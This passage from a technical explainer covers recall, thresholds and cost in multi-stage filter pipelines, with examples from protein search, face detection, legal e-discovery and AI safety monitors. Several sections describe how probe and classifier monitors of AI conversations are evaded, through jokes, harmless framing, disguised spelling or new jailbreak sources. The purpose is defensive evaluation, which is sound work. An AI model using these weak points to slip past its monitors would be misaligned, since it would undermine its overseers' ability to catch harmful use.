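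Building and running the two stages took 0.83% as much computation as training the model. Running the classifier took less than a third of that, and preparing its training data took most of the rest. If the escalated documents were average in length, running the classifier on every document would have raised the total to about 3.5%. A team with a large training budget might well accept the extra computation to avoid the blocklist's recall ceiling.

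O'Brien and colleagues trained models with several versions of the filter, including one that removed everything the blocklist flagged. They tested each model's knowledge of biological threats in two ways. One was a multiple-choice test that left out questions other models could answer from the options alone. In the other, the model rated each possible answer without seeing the others. Random guessing scores 25% on both.

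| Filtering | Multiple choice | Separate answers | General knowledge (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist alone | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist alone, then both stages in the final phase | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

Every version brought the model close to chance on the second test but left it about ten points above chance on the first. The differences between versions are small and, with one model for each, hard to separate from random variation. Adding the classifier seems to have done little harm to safety and may have preserved some general knowledge.

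The filtered models were also resistant to learning the missing knowledge during up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text. They could still use dangerous information included in a prompt.

### Label mismatch

Label mismatch occurs when a team trains or tests a filter using labels for something easier to identify, such as a topic or a source, instead of the real target. The measured recall then applies to the substitute, so the blocklist's 98% recall is less reassuring than it looks.

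O'Brien and colleagues wanted to remove dangerous knowledge wherever it appeared, but most of their labels came from a published set of scientific papers. They built the blocklist from some of these papers and tested it on others. To add variety, they had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles. These rewrites made up about three quarters of the paper-based targets in the test. They told the model to keep all technical terminology in the lectures, which makes the lectures easy for a keyword list to find.

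They also labelled about 75,000 web documents, but only ones the blocklist had already escalated, so the test could not include any web document the blocklist missed. As expected, adding about 1,000 web targets raised the measured recall from 98.02% to 98.21% but left the implied number of misses at about 194. The blocklist's recall on ordinary web text is therefore unknown.

The team did not measure the filter's errors on the real training data because labelling enough of it would have been too difficult. They argue that recall must be high because the models lost so much knowledge. That loss is better evidence because it does not depend on document labels, but the questions in the knowledge test came from papers in the same set. Knowledge that appears mainly in other kinds of document could have survived without affecting the scores.

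Label mismatch can hide many missed targets. Suppose a filter detects a topic, and 400 of the 500 real targets are on that topic. The filter finds 98% of those 400, or 392, but only 10% of the other 100, such as requests that use code words or present a dangerous task as a harmless one. Its recall is 98% on the topic but only 402 out of 500, or about 80%, on the real targets. This difference matters in practice because OpenAI has used a topic filter as the first stage of a safety system.

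### Testing a filter on its worst slice

The following procedure helps to expose systematic misses before the filter goes into use.

1. Collect targets by a route that does not involve the filter. Possible sources include user reports, past incidents, examples written by experts and a random sample of all inputs. Do not rely on inputs that the filter has already passed.
2. Label them according to the real target, not the topic or source that the filter learned to detect.
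3. Keep some sources entirely out of the training data. The decision trees that caught 95.9% of jailbreaks from familiar sources caught only 26.0% from new ones, and a random split of the same data would have hidden this.
4. Make altered copies of known targets, for example with synonyms, disguised spelling, translation or a long passage of harmless text around them.
5. Divide the targets into slices by type, length and language, and measure the filter's recall on each.
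6. Lower the threshold and measure again, to see which misses are near-threshold and which are systematic.
7. Report the recall of the worst slice alongside the overall figure.

Here is how the results might look for the running example:

| Slice | Targets | Found at 5% pass-through | Recall | Found at 10% pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, in English | 300 | 291 | 97% | 299 |
| Long, in English | 120 | 108 | 90% | 117 |
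| Other languages | 50 | 36 | 72% | 39 |
| Disguised spelling | 30 | 15 | 50% | 16 |

The overall recall of 90% depends on most targets being short and in English. If people who want to avoid detection switch to disguised spelling, the pipeline's recall ceiling falls towards 50%. Doubling the pass-through rate recovers 17 of the 21 misses in the two English slices, but only 4 of the 29 in the other two slices. Those 29 are mostly systematic misses, so a different filter would help this team catch them more than a lower threshold would.

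Recall estimates from small slices are uncertain. With 15 of 30 targets found, the true recall for disguised spelling could plausibly be from about 33% to 67%. A team that tests dozens of small slices will find some that look bad by chance, so it should collect new targets for the worst slice and test it again.

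## Setting the threshold and dividing the budget

A stricter filter threshold saves money but loses targets. To set one, a team can start from the recall it wants from the whole pipeline and work back:

1. Choose the recall goal. With 500 targets and a goal of 90%, the pipeline may miss 50.
2. Divide those misses between the stages, for example 25 each.
3. Using labelled targets, find the strictest filter threshold that stays within the filter's share. Here the filter must pass 475 of the 500, a recall of 95%.
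4. Run the filter at that threshold on a sample of ordinary inputs and count how many pass. This gives the pass-through rate, and the sample needs no labels.
5. Set the later stage's threshold using only the targets that passed the filter, because its conditional recall is what counts. It must find 450 of the 475, or 94.7%.
6. Work out the cost. If it is too high, try a different split, a better filter or a lower goal.

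When a later stage has no threshold to adjust, the filter's recall must be at least the pipeline's recall goal divided by that stage's conditional recall. If that conditional recall stays at 90%, a goal of 88% requires a filter with at least 97.8% recall, and no filter can raise the pipeline's recall to 92%.

### What a pass-through rate costs

Let c₁ be the cost of running the filter on one input, c₂ the cost of running the later stage on one input, and p the pass-through rate. The average cost per input is

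C = c₁ + p × c₂

If the filter costs 1 unit per input, the later stage costs 100, and 5% of inputs pass the filter, the pipeline costs 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 6 units per input, against 100 for the later stage alone. The filter saves money as long as c₁/c₂ + p is less than 1, where c₁ and c₂ are the per-input costs of the filter and the later stage, and p is the fraction of inputs that pass.

With more stages, each one runs only on the inputs that passed all the stages before it:

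C = c₁ + p₁c₂ + p₁p₂c₃ + …

Here p₁ is the share of inputs that the first stage passes, p₂ is the share of those that the second stage passes, and so on.

One can also use the formula to compare how long each stage takes per sequence. In the *CUDAMPF* benchmark, HMMER's first filter took 72% of the running time to process all the sequences, and the second took 21% to process the 2.2% that passed. The second filter therefore takes about 13 times as long per sequence as the first. By the same calculation, the final stage takes roughly 100 times as long per sequence as the first filter.

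In a pipeline like this, extra recall adds little running time. If the first filter passed twice as many sequences, the later steps would take at most about twice as long, and the whole search would take 28% longer. With an activation probe as the filter, p × c₂ accounts for nearly all the compute, so doubling the pass-through rate almost doubles the total.

Eddy used the same reasoning when he designed HMMER3. If the first filter passes one sequence in 50, the final algorithm takes up more of the running time than the filter only when it is more than 50 times slower per sequence. The standard version was about 500 times slower, so he rewrote it to run about 16 times faster.

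### Why the last few points of recall cost the most

Suppose the filter's scores follow normal distributions with standard deviation 1, centered at 0 for non-targets and at d for targets. The larger d is, the better the filter separates the two groups.

To reach 95% recall, the threshold must lie 1.645 standard deviations below the targets' mean, because 95% of a bell curve lies above that point. If d is 2, the threshold is 2 − 1.645 = 0.355, and about 36% of non-targets score higher than that. When targets are rare, this is almost exactly the pass-through rate. The same calculation gives the other figures:

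| Filter's recall | Pass-through rate if d = 2 | Pass-through rate if d = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 24% | 4% |
| 95% | 36% | 9% |
| 99% | 63% | 25% |
| 99.9% | 86% | 54% |

Only a few targets have very low scores, but many non-targets do. As the threshold falls, it moves into the thin tail of the targets' curve and towards the thick middle of the non-targets' curve, so each further target brings more non-targets with it. At threshold t, one more percentage point of recall adds

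exp(d²/2 − dt)

percentage points of non-targets. (This is the height of the non-targets' curve at t divided by the height of the targets' curve.) With d = 3, it is about 1.5 at 95% recall, 12 at 99% and 118 at 99.9%. If one input in 2,000 is a target, each extra target at 95% recall sends the later stage about 3,100 more inputs. At 99% recall, each extra target sends it about 24,000.

Improving the filter can therefore help more than carefully tuning the threshold. At 99% recall, raising d from 2 to 3 cuts the pass-through rate from 63% to 25%.

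Real scores rarely follow bell curves, and if the filter systematically misses some targets, it must pass even more inputs to gain the last few points of recall. If 97% of targets follow the curve with d = 3 but the other 3% score like non-targets, the filter must pass about 68% of all inputs to reach 99% recall, instead of 25%.

### Dividing the misses between two stages

The next table compares four ways to divide 50 misses in the running example of 1,000,000 inputs. It assumes bell-shaped scores for both stages and independent errors. One run of the filter costs 1 unit, and one run of the later stage costs 100.

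| Missed by the filter | Missed by the later stage | Inputs the later stage examines | Cost per input | Non-targets wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | about 65,000 | 7.5 | about 3,600 |
| 25 | 25 | about 100,000 | 11.0 | about 2,300 |
| 10 | 40 | about 192,000 | 20.2 | about 2,600 |
| 5 | 45 | about 275,000 | 28.5 | about 3,200 |

Allowing the filter most of the misses keeps the cost down, but the later stage must then find 450 of the 460 targets it receives. That requires a loose threshold, which flags more non-targets. Splitting the misses evenly costs about 50% more but flags about a third fewer non-targets.

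The two splits that allow the filter ten misses or fewer send more inputs to the later stage and produce more false flags than the even split. If the filter may miss only five targets, the later stage may miss 45, but that makes its threshold only slightly stricter, and it has nearly three times as many inputs to examine. The best split depends on each stage's accuracy, so a team should build this table from its own data.

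If a team knows only the later stage's standalone recall, and that stage judges each input by itself, the team can set a safe budget using the lower bound on pipeline recall, r₁ + r₂ − 1. For example, if each of two stages misses 25 of the 500 targets when tested on all of them, the pipeline misses at most 50.

### Viola and Jones: a recall goal for every stage

Viola and Jones built their face detector by holding every stage to the same two limits. The designer chooses the lowest detection rate (their term for recall) and the highest false positive rate that any stage may have. The training procedure then adds stages one at a time:

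1. Train a new stage on faces and non-faces, starting with very few image features.
2. Lower its threshold until, on a separate validation set, it keeps the required share of the faces that reached it.
3. If it still passes too many non-faces, add features and repeat.
4. Run the cascade built so far on images that contain no faces, and use its false detections to train the next stage.

Training stops when the whole cascade's false positive rate is low enough. The stages' rates multiply, so if each of ten stages keeps 99% of faces, the cascade keeps 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. Each stage can pass as many as 30% of non-faces, because the cascade then passes only 0.30¹⁰, or about six in a million.

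The goal for each stage has to rise with the number of stages. The final detector had 38, and 0.99³⁸ is only 68%. On a standard test set with 507 faces, it found up to 94.1%, which works out at about 99.8% per stage. (It examines many overlapping windows, so each face gets several chances.)

The 38 stages used 6,060 features in total, but the detector computed an average of only eight per window. The first stage had two features and discarded about half of the non-faces, and the second had ten features. By the formula for average computation, these two stages should need about 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 7 features per window.

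Viola and Jones could find more faces by loosening the last stage, but only up to a point. Once that stage passed everything it received, they had to loosen the stage before it. Their results also show how expensive the last few faces were:

| False detections in the test set | Faces found |
|---|---|
| 10 | 76.1% |
| 50 | 91.4% |
| 167 | 93.9% |
| 422 | 94.1% |

The last step added 255 false detections and about one face.

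Using the same limits for every stage is convenient but probably doesn't minimise computation. Viola and Jones considered choosing the number of stages, their features and their thresholds together to minimise it, but judged the best combination extremely hard to find. The simple method still worked well in an early experiment, where a cascade of ten 20-feature stages was about as accurate as a single 200-feature classifier and almost ten times as fast.

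### HMMER3: a fixed share of random sequences

HMMER3's first filter should pass 2% of random sequences, and its second should pass 0.1%. These settings control the pass-through rate, and therefore the amount of computation, but not the recall. The manual for *hmmscan*, one of HMMER's search programs, still lists 2% as the default for the first filter.

This method needs no labelled targets, because the scores of random sequences follow a curve of known shape and the program can locate that curve by scoring about 200 of them. Eddy checked the 2% setting on 11,912 protein families. For almost all of them, the share of random sequences that passed was within a factor of about two of 2%, except on very short sequences, where the filter could be up to five times too strict. Real proteins with a skewed composition can pass far more often, which was the main reason some searches ran up to 20 times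 slower than usual.

Eddy measured the loss of sensitivity by searching about 516,000 real sequences for members of all these families. With the filters off, he found 799,893 strong matches. The first filter lost 718 of them (0.09%), and all the filters together lost 2,701 (0.3%). Most of the other losses came from the step that removes sequences with a skewed composition. *NEAR*, a more recent paper on protein search, also reports that the first filter keeps essentially all the pairs that the full analysis would accept.

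The 0.3% is the loss from the filters alone, and HMMER also misses any related proteins that its final stage fails to detect. Eddy also counted only matches strong enough to appear by chance only about once in 10,000 searches. Weaker matches are more likely to fall below a filter's threshold, so the filters may lose a larger share of them.

Other filters could lose far more targets under the same rule. If target and non-target scores follow normal distributions with equal spread and means d standard deviations apart, a filter that passes 2% of non-targets has a recall of 48% when d is 2, 83% when d is 3 and 99.8% when d is 5. A team that copies HMMER's setting still has to measure its own filter's recall.

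### How many labelled targets a team needs

Even if all of 100 randomly chosen targets pass the filter, its true recall could still be below 100%, because the sample may have missed the difficult targets. If the true recall is r, the chance that all 100 pass is r¹⁰⁰. Setting this chance to 0.05 gives a 95% lower confidence bound on recall of 0.05^(1/100), or about 97%.

For other sample sizes, the bound is 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 1 − 3/n:

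| Targets tested, all of which pass | 95% lower bound on recall |
|---|---|
| 30 | 90.5% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 100 | 97% |
| 299 | 99% |
| 2,995 | 99.9% |

Showing 99% recall takes 299 targets if the filter misses none, 473 if it misses one and 628 if it misses two. If 95 of 100 targets pass, the lower bound on recall is only about 90%, so a team that needs 95% recall cannot rely on a threshold that 95% of its sampled targets pass.

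The bound for 100 targets also holds if the team sets the threshold at the lowest score in the sample, so that all 100 pass. For this threshold to have a true recall below 97%, all 100 must have scored in the top 97% of all targets, and the chance of that is again 0.97¹⁰⁰. The bound no longer holds if the team tries several filters on the same 100 targets and reports the best one, because that filter may have done best by luck.

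The sample must also resemble the targets the pipeline will receive. At a prevalence of 0.05%, a team would need to label about 600,000 random inputs to find 299 targets, so most teams will use targets from past incidents or published collections. The bound then applies only to similar targets, and the team can learn whether it holds for others only by checking discarded inputs after deployment.

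### Escalating the most uncertain inputs

A first stage that can both flag and clear inputs can escalate the ones it is least sure about instead of the ones with the highest scores. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, on conversations whose text suggests that serious harm could follow. Their probe reads the activations of the language model Llama-3.3-70B.

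McKenzie and colleagues' system scores a whole batch of inputs with a probe, finds the median score and sends the k% of inputs nearest to it to a second language model. For those inputs, it averages the two scores. The others keep the probe's score. They used the median instead of a score of 0.5 because the probe's scores were not reliable probabilities. They also tried sending the inputs with the highest or lowest scores, and using the second model's score alone instead of the average, but the median rule with averaging gave the most consistent results.

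At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe found 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language model found 55%, so neither would be adequate as the only monitor. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that a first filter could accept a false positive rate of 20% to 40%, where the probe finds many more of these conversations. By the cost formula, the filter would then cut calls to the later stage by a factor of only 2.5 to 5.

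The combined system did better than the probe alone and often matched a language model with a third to a half of the compute. For example, using a fine-tuned eight-billion-parameter model on the 40% of inputs nearest the median and the probe on the rest worked as well as using the model on every input. The combination did not beat the best language model. *Beyond Linear Probes* applies a similar rule to up to five stages, running each only if the estimated probability of harm so far is between τ and 1 − τ. With a suitable τ, this often did about as well as running all five on every input.

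Half the conversations in McKenzie and colleagues' test sets were high-stakes, so the median score fell near the boundary between the two groups. When targets are rare, the median falls among ordinary non-targets. In the running example, with bell-shaped scores, the 20% of inputs nearest the median would include only one or two of the 500 targets, while the top 20% would include about 491. The probe could still flag high-scoring targets by itself, but nearly all the inputs sent to the later stage would be non-targets. A pipeline for rare targets should instead escalate inputs that score near its flagging threshold.

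Sending only uncertain inputs to the second model also fails when the probe is confidently wrong. McKenzie and colleagues found that jokes could lower the probe's score for a high-stakes request, and so could a harmless setting, such as a request for a travel itinerary that ends by asking how to harass people. If the score falls far enough, the input no longer counts as uncertain, and the second model never examines it.

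### Escalating where the later stage would help

Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, escalate the inputs on which they expect the later stage to improve the answer. They define an input's delegation value as

v = (later stage's probability for the correct label) − (probe's probability for the correct label)

If the probe gives a dangerous request a 10% chance of being dangerous and the later stage gives it 90%, v is +0.8. If v is negative, the later stage would make the answer worse.

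The correct label of a new input is unknown, so Pona and colleagues train a second probe to predict v from the same activations. They compute v for labelled training examples by running both the first probe and the later stage. In use, the system escalates an input if its predicted v exceeds a threshold, and the later stage's score then replaces the first probe's. It can decide on each input without waiting for a batch.

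In one test conversation, a user asked how to damage someone's car tyres. The first probe classified the conversation as low-stakes with high confidence, so the uncertainty rule did not escalate it. The second probe predicted that the later stage would help, and that stage corrected the mistake.

Pona and colleagues used four of McKenzie and colleagues' test sets and a smaller monitored model. With at most 35% of inputs escalated, they compared their method with the median rule:

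| Later stage | Gain in accuracy | Gain in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Strong (27 billion parameters) | 2.8 points | 4.0 points |
| Weak (1 billion parameters) | 6.6 points | 4.4 points |

The weak later stage was less accurate overall than the probe, so escalating more inputs could make the results worse. Even when Pona and colleagues allowed their method to escalate 80% of inputs, it escalated only about 35%.

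The gains are modest partly because the second probe predicts v imperfectly. For the strong later stage, the rank correlation between predicted and actual values was only 0.33. Both probes also use the same activations, so neither can detect a target that leaves no trace in them. Finally, v gives equal weight to correcting a false alarm and correcting a miss. When targets are rare, most of the errors worth correcting may be false alarms, so a team that cares mainly about recall would need to give misses more weight.

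Routing search queries poses a similar prediction problem. In *Adaptive Re-Ranking*, Genc, Korukluoglu and Allan (2026) trained a router to pick one of three options for each query: keyword search alone, keyword search with a light reranker, or keyword search with a heavy one. On the training queries, a perfect router would have given better results than always using the heavy reranker, in less than half the time. The trained router picked the best option for only 65% of test queries. Its ranking quality ranged from 17.5% worse to 4.0% better than always using the heavy reranker, depending on the dataset.

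The keyword index alone was the best option for nearly 60% of the training queries, but not all of these queries were easy. Their average quality score was only about 0.2 out of 1 with any of the three options. For many of them, the index had probably not included the relevant documents in the 50 it passed on, so neither reranker could help.

### What the guarantees cover

Calibrate-Then-Delegate can guarantee either a maximum escalation rate or a maximum error rate, while keeping the other as low as it can. To guarantee an escalation rate of at most 30%, for example, it works through a list of candidate thresholds, starting with the strictest. For each one, it tests whether the calibration data rule out a true escalation rate above 30%, and it stops at the first threshold that fails. It then picks the passing threshold with the best results on separate data.

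With a chosen probability, such as 90%, the calibration data will lead to a threshold that meets the limit. This guarantee assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration data, so it does not cover attackers who change their methods.

Pona and colleagues checked this on 500 random splits of their data. With a limit of 30% and a permitted failure rate of 10%, the full method exceeded the limit in 3.0% of splits with the strong later stage and 4.0% with the weak one. They then asked for an accuracy of at least 80%, with the same permitted failure rate and the strong later stage:

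| | With the statistical test | Accepting any threshold that reached 80% on the calibration data |
|---|---|---|
| Splits in which accuracy fell below 80% | 5.6% | 43.6% |
| Splits in which the method chose a threshold | 66.0% | 99.2% |
| Average escalation rate | 45.2% | 20.8% |

The statistical test is hard to pass because it requires a safety margin. With about 555 calibration examples, the observed error rate must be below about 18% to show that the true rate is at most 20%. In a third of the splits, no threshold had an observed error rate that low.

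The experiments guarantee a level of accuracy, which is much weaker than guaranteeing recall. If half of all inputs are targets and every error is a missed target, a system with 80% accuracy finds only 60% of the targets. When targets are rarer, recall can be even lower at the same accuracy.

A team could use the same kind of test to guarantee recall by calibrating on targets alone. The team would start with the loosest filter threshold, test whether the data rule out a recall below the goal, and tighten the threshold until the test fails. For a goal of 99% recall at 95% confidence, the test would fail even at the loosest threshold if there were fewer than 299 labelled targets.

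## Measuring recall when most inputs are discarded unexamined

Once a pipeline is running, its team can easily check the inputs that passed the filter, because the later stage has already examined them. In the running example, a team that labelled all 50,000 of those inputs would find 450 targets, of which the later stage flagged 405. The team might then report a recall of 90%, but the real recall is 81%, because the filter discarded another 50 targets that nobody examined. The filter would appear to have a recall of 100%, since it passed every target in the team's data.

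Medical researchers call this verification bias. Doctors tend to order a definitive test, such as a biopsy, for patients whose first test was positive. A study that counts only patients with a definitive result therefore includes few of the cases the first test missed, and it overstates that test's sensitivity.

### Correcting for unequal checking

The statisticians Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction in 1983. It requires definitive results for at least some of the inputs that the first test rejected. The team works out the share of targets separately for passed and discarded inputs, then multiplies each share by the size of the whole group:

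filter's recall = aN₁ / (aN₁ + eN₀)

Here N₁ and N₀ are the numbers of passed and discarded inputs, a is the share of targets among the passed inputs that were checked, and e, the elusion rate, is the share of targets among the discarded inputs that were checked.

Suppose the team labels all 50,000 passed inputs and a random tenth (95,000) of the discarded inputs. It finds 450 targets among the passed inputs and, on average, five in the discard sample.

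| | Counting only the checked inputs | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Targets discarded | 5 | 50 |
| Filter's recall | 98.9% | 90% |
| Filter's false positive rate | 34% | 5% |

Without the correction, the filter's recall looks too high and its false positive rate looks far too high, because the checked inputs include everything the filter passed but only a tenth of what it discarded.

The corrected figure is still uncertain. A count of five is consistent with a true average between about 1.6 and 11.7, so the discard pile could hold between 16 and 117 targets, and the filter's recall could be between 79% and 97%.

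The correction also assumes that, within each group, targets are no more likely than non-targets to be checked. User complaints break this assumption, so they are a good source of examples but can't be used to estimate e. If a team checks 1,000 discards because users complained about them, and 20 turn out to be targets, the formula applies that 2% rate to the whole discard pile and gives an estimate of 19,000 misses.

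### In re Biomet

A 2013 US product-liability case shows how easily people can misread an elusion rate. Hundreds of plaintiffs sued Biomet over its M2a Magnum hip implant, and Biomet had to hand over the relevant documents in its files. As described earlier, the court relied on an estimate that covered only the search terms.

Biomet first used keywords to cut 19.5 million documents to 3.9 million, and removing duplicates left 2.5 million. It then chose which of these to produce using predictive coding, in which software learns from lawyers' decisions which documents are relevant. Only a random sample of the 15.6 million documents without a keyword was reviewed.

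The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Indiana's *Order Regarding Discovery of ESI* (ESI is electronically stored information) gives the sampled rates as ranges, each with 99% confidence. The midpoints and document counts below follow from them:

| | Documents | Share relevant | Midpoint | Relevant documents at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole collection | 19.5 million | 1.37% to 2.47% | 1.92% | about 374,000 |
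| No keyword | 15.6 million | 0.55% to 1.33% | 0.94% | about 147,000 |
| At least one keyword (by subtraction) | 3.9 million | | 5.8% | about 228,000 |

The keywords therefore lost about 147,000 of 374,000 relevant documents, or 39%, and their recall was about 61%, close to the 60% that Grossman and Cormack cite. Documents with a keyword were about six times as likely to be relevant as the rest, but the discard pile was four times as large, so its low rate still added up to more than a third of the total. In general,

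share of targets lost = elusion rate × share of inputs discarded / prevalence

which here is 0.94% × 80% / 1.92%.

The ranges leave the keywords' recall quite uncertain. Backstop LLP's *Federal court approves pre-predictive coding keyword filtration based on faulty math* (2013), a blog post by a company that sells predictive coding, combines the opposite ends of the two ranges. Recall was 82% if the whole collection had the highest plausible rate of relevant documents and the discard pile the lowest, and 22% in the reverse case.

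Both extremes are very unlikely, because each requires two separate estimates to be badly wrong in opposite directions. The width of the ranges implies samples of about 4,100 documents each, with about 79 relevant documents in one and 38 in the other. If the samples were independent, a 95% interval for the keywords' recall runs from roughly 42% to 73%. Even at the top of that range, more than a quarter of the relevant documents never reached the software.

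The software and the lawyers would have missed more relevant documents. The only recall figure the court could trace for predictive coding was 75%, which the defendants in another case had proposed as sufficient. At that level, Biomet would have found 0.61 × 0.75, or about 46%, of the relevant documents.

### The arguments and the ruling

The Steering Committee of plaintiffs' lawyers wanted Biomet to return to the 19.5 million documents and apply predictive coding to all of them, with both sides training the software together. It argued that the keyword search had tainted every later step, and cited studies, including one from 1985, in which such searches found less than a quarter of the relevant documents. It expected the full production to be about 10 million documents instead of 2.5 million. Biomet had invited it to suggest more search terms, but the Committee replied that it did not know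 the company's internal vocabulary well enough.

Biomet's main argument was cost. It had already spent about $1.07 million and expected to spend between $2 million and $3.25 million in total, and starting again would cost millions more. The Committee replied that Biomet had taken that risk by starting after some plaintiffs' lawyers told it to wait until the cases were before a single judge. Biomet also offered to hand over the remaining non-privileged documents from the 2.5 million so that the Committee could check its choices. That check would have exposed the software's errors, but not any relevant documents that the keyword search had already excluded.

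Judge Robert Miller ruled for Biomet on 18 April 2013, holding that the company's procedure met its legal obligations even if another method might work better. Under the rule of proportionality, the likely benefit of further searching has to justify its cost. Miller accepted that predictive coding might well find more documents, but concluded from the sampled rates that the number would be comparatively modest. He said the Committee would have to pay for the larger search if it wanted one.

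Backstop LLP calls the mistake behind that conclusion the "low-prevalence illusion". In its example, 5% of a million documents are relevant. A party that hands over only half of the relevant documents has classified 97.5% of the collection correctly, and a party that hands over nothing has classified 95% correctly.

The ruling might have been defensible if it had used the right number. According to Backstop LLP, Biomet put the extra vendor charges at $2 million, not including the cost of having lawyers read the documents. If the software had found 75% of the 147,000 missing documents, or about 110,000, each would have cost about $18 plus the reading. A judge could reasonably find that too expensive or a bargain, depending on what the documents were likely to contain. But 110,000 is not a modest number compared with the 228,000 documents that the keywords had found.

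That summer, the Committee asked the court to make Biomet identify the documents it had used to train the software, so that the Committee could suggest better search terms. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Indiana's *Memorandum and Order* (2013), Judge Miller found that he had no power to order this, because Biomet had already handed over the relevant training documents and the rules do not cover how a party used them. But he called Biomet's position "troubling" and urged it to reconsider.

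### Later practice in US courts

Courts have continued to allow keyword filtering before machine review. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, decided in July 2026, LinkedIn ran 25 search strings and gave the results to a generative AI tool that decided which documents were relevant. The plaintiffs asked the court to forbid the search strings. Judge Laurel Beeler refused and, according to DLA Piper (2026), cited the Biomet ruling as support. She noted that the plaintiffs had never argued that the strings were too narrow, and that the files of two of the 19 employees involved totaled about 800 gigabytes.

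She also refused to make LinkedIn disclose an elusion estimate. Toal, Chepiga and Gotler (2026) explain in *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* that a party that wants such figures must first point to a specific deficiency in what it received. This is hard to do because an elusion sample is the most direct evidence of a deficiency, and only the other side can take one.

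eDiscovery Today's *Request to Use TAR Denied by Special Master* (2022) describes a case with the opposite outcome on combining the two methods. The makers of a breast implant asked to add machine review after their search terms. The special masters, who were managing the dispute for the court, told them to keep to their original plan, in which people read everything that the search terms found. This did not help recall at the keyword step, because the search terms stayed in place.

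Some parties now agree on tests in advance. In *James v. Cerebras*, a copyright case about the training of language models, the judge approved such a protocol in July 2026. According to Twigger's *The First Stipulated ESI Protocol For Generative AI Review*, a party that uses search terms must test the documents that match none of them. A party that uses AI to exclude documents must sample the excluded ones, report recall, precision and the elusion rate, and take corrective measures if the elusion rate exceeds 3%. Twigger considers that limit demanding.

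A 3% limit on elusion would have been very lenient for Biomet's keywords, which lost 39% of the relevant documents with an elusion rate of 0.94%. To find 80% of the relevant documents, Biomet would have needed an elusion rate of 0.48% or less. In the running example, a filter that discarded every input would have an elusion rate of only 0.05%. A limit on elusion therefore means little until someone converts it into recall, using the prevalence and the size of the discard pile.

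### A random sample of the discard pile

The simplest way to estimate an elusion rate is to draw discards at random and label them. About 4,000 discards were enough for a rough estimate in Biomet, because nearly 1% of the discard pile was relevant. When targets are much rarer, most samples of that size contain no targets.

A sample of the discard pile may contain no targets even if the filter missed some. The 3/n bound used earlier for labelled targets (the rule of three) then gives an upper limit on the elusion rate. For a sample of 10,000, that limit is about 0.03% with 95% confidence, which allows up to about 285 misses in a discard pile of 950,000.

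| Discards sampled, none of them a target | Most misses the discard pile could hold | Lowest recall for the filter, given 450 targets passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,850 | 14% |
| 10,000 | 285 | 61% |
| 57,000 | 50 | 90% |
| 150,000 | 19 | 96% |

Showing that the filter misses at most 50 targets therefore takes a sample of about 57,000 discarded inputs with no targets among them, which is more inputs than pass the filter. A filter that misses exactly 50 has only about a 5% chance of producing such a sample, because 57,000 discarded inputs would contain three of those misses on average. For a filter that misses ten, the chance is about 55%. Finding one target in the sample raises the upper bound on misses from 50 to 79, so a team should base its sample size on the number of misses it expects, with some allowance for an unlucky sample.

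Labelling errors matter more here than in most tests. If a reader wrongly marks one non-target in 1,000 as a target, a sample of 10,000 yields about ten false misses, while the discard pile in the example would contribute only 0.5 real ones on average. Rereading the few inputs marked as targets fixes this with little extra work. Targets that the reader overlooks are harder to deal with. If the reader recognises only 70% of targets, finding none in a sample of 10,000 is consistent with up to about 407 misses in the discard pile, instead of 285.

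Legal reviewers often disagree about which documents are relevant. Grossman and Cormack cite studies in which one competent team marked as relevant no more than about 70% of the documents that another had. They conclude that even an excellent review will usually appear to have a recall of about 70% when measured against an independent one. Such estimates are still useful for comparing two filters, as long as both are measured against the same labels.

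An elusion sample also measures only the targets lost at the filter. In the running example, the later stage rejects another 45 targets, so sampling only the discard pile leaves out almost half of the pipeline's misses. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* calls validation based only on an elusion sample inadequate and recommends sampling the reviewed documents too. For a pipeline with keywords, software and human readers, Grossman and Cormack recommend separate random samples from four groups: documents the readers marked relevant, documents they marked irrelevant, documents the software excluded and documents the keywords excluded.

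### Sampling more where misses are likely

If the filter produces a score, many of its misses probably lie just below the threshold, so a team can sample that region more heavily. To correct for the uneven sampling, the team weights each target it finds by one divided by that target's known chance of selection. The Begg–Greenes correction is the simplest case of this inverse-probability weighting, with one weight for passed inputs and another for discards.

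Take the split described earlier, in which 30 of the 50 missed targets are among the 30,000 discards just below the threshold, and the other 20 are scattered among the remaining 920,000. The team can afford 10,000 labels:

| Region | Discards | Sampled | Weight of each target found | Targets found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 30,000 | 2,000 | 15 | 2 |
| Everything else | 920,000 | 8,000 | 115 | 0.17 |

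If the sample contains two targets from the first region and none from the second, the estimate is 2 × 15 = 30 misses. Ignoring the weights would give 2/10,000 × 950,000 = 190.

Over repeated samples, the weighted estimate averages 50 with a standard error of 52, compared with 69 for a simple random sample of the same size. The improvement is small because misses in the second region are rarely sampled but have large weights. About 84% of the time, the sample includes none of them, and the estimate covers only the near-threshold misses. When it includes one, the estimate rises by 115. If all 50 misses were just below the threshold, the standard error would fall to 26.

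Weighted sampling therefore works well for near-threshold misses and poorly for systematic ones. It can even loosen the worst-case limit on misses. Finding no targets in a sample of 8,000 discards from the second region still allows for up to 345 misses there, more than the 285 allowed for the entire discard pile when a simple random sample contains no targets. If the sample skips the low-scoring region altogether, inputs there have no chance of selection and so no valid weight. The estimate then omits that region, and nothing in the result shows the omission.

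A keyword list produces no score to sample by, so a team could sample more heavily from discards that score highly on a different test, such as embedding similarity to known targets, and use the same weights.

### Sending a random share past the filter

The next method, which particle physicists rely on, sends some inputs to the later stage whether or not they pass the filter. A collider produces far more collisions than an experiment can store, so a fast system called a trigger selects which ones to keep. Physicists also record a small share of collisions regardless of the trigger's output, and use them to measure what the trigger rejects.

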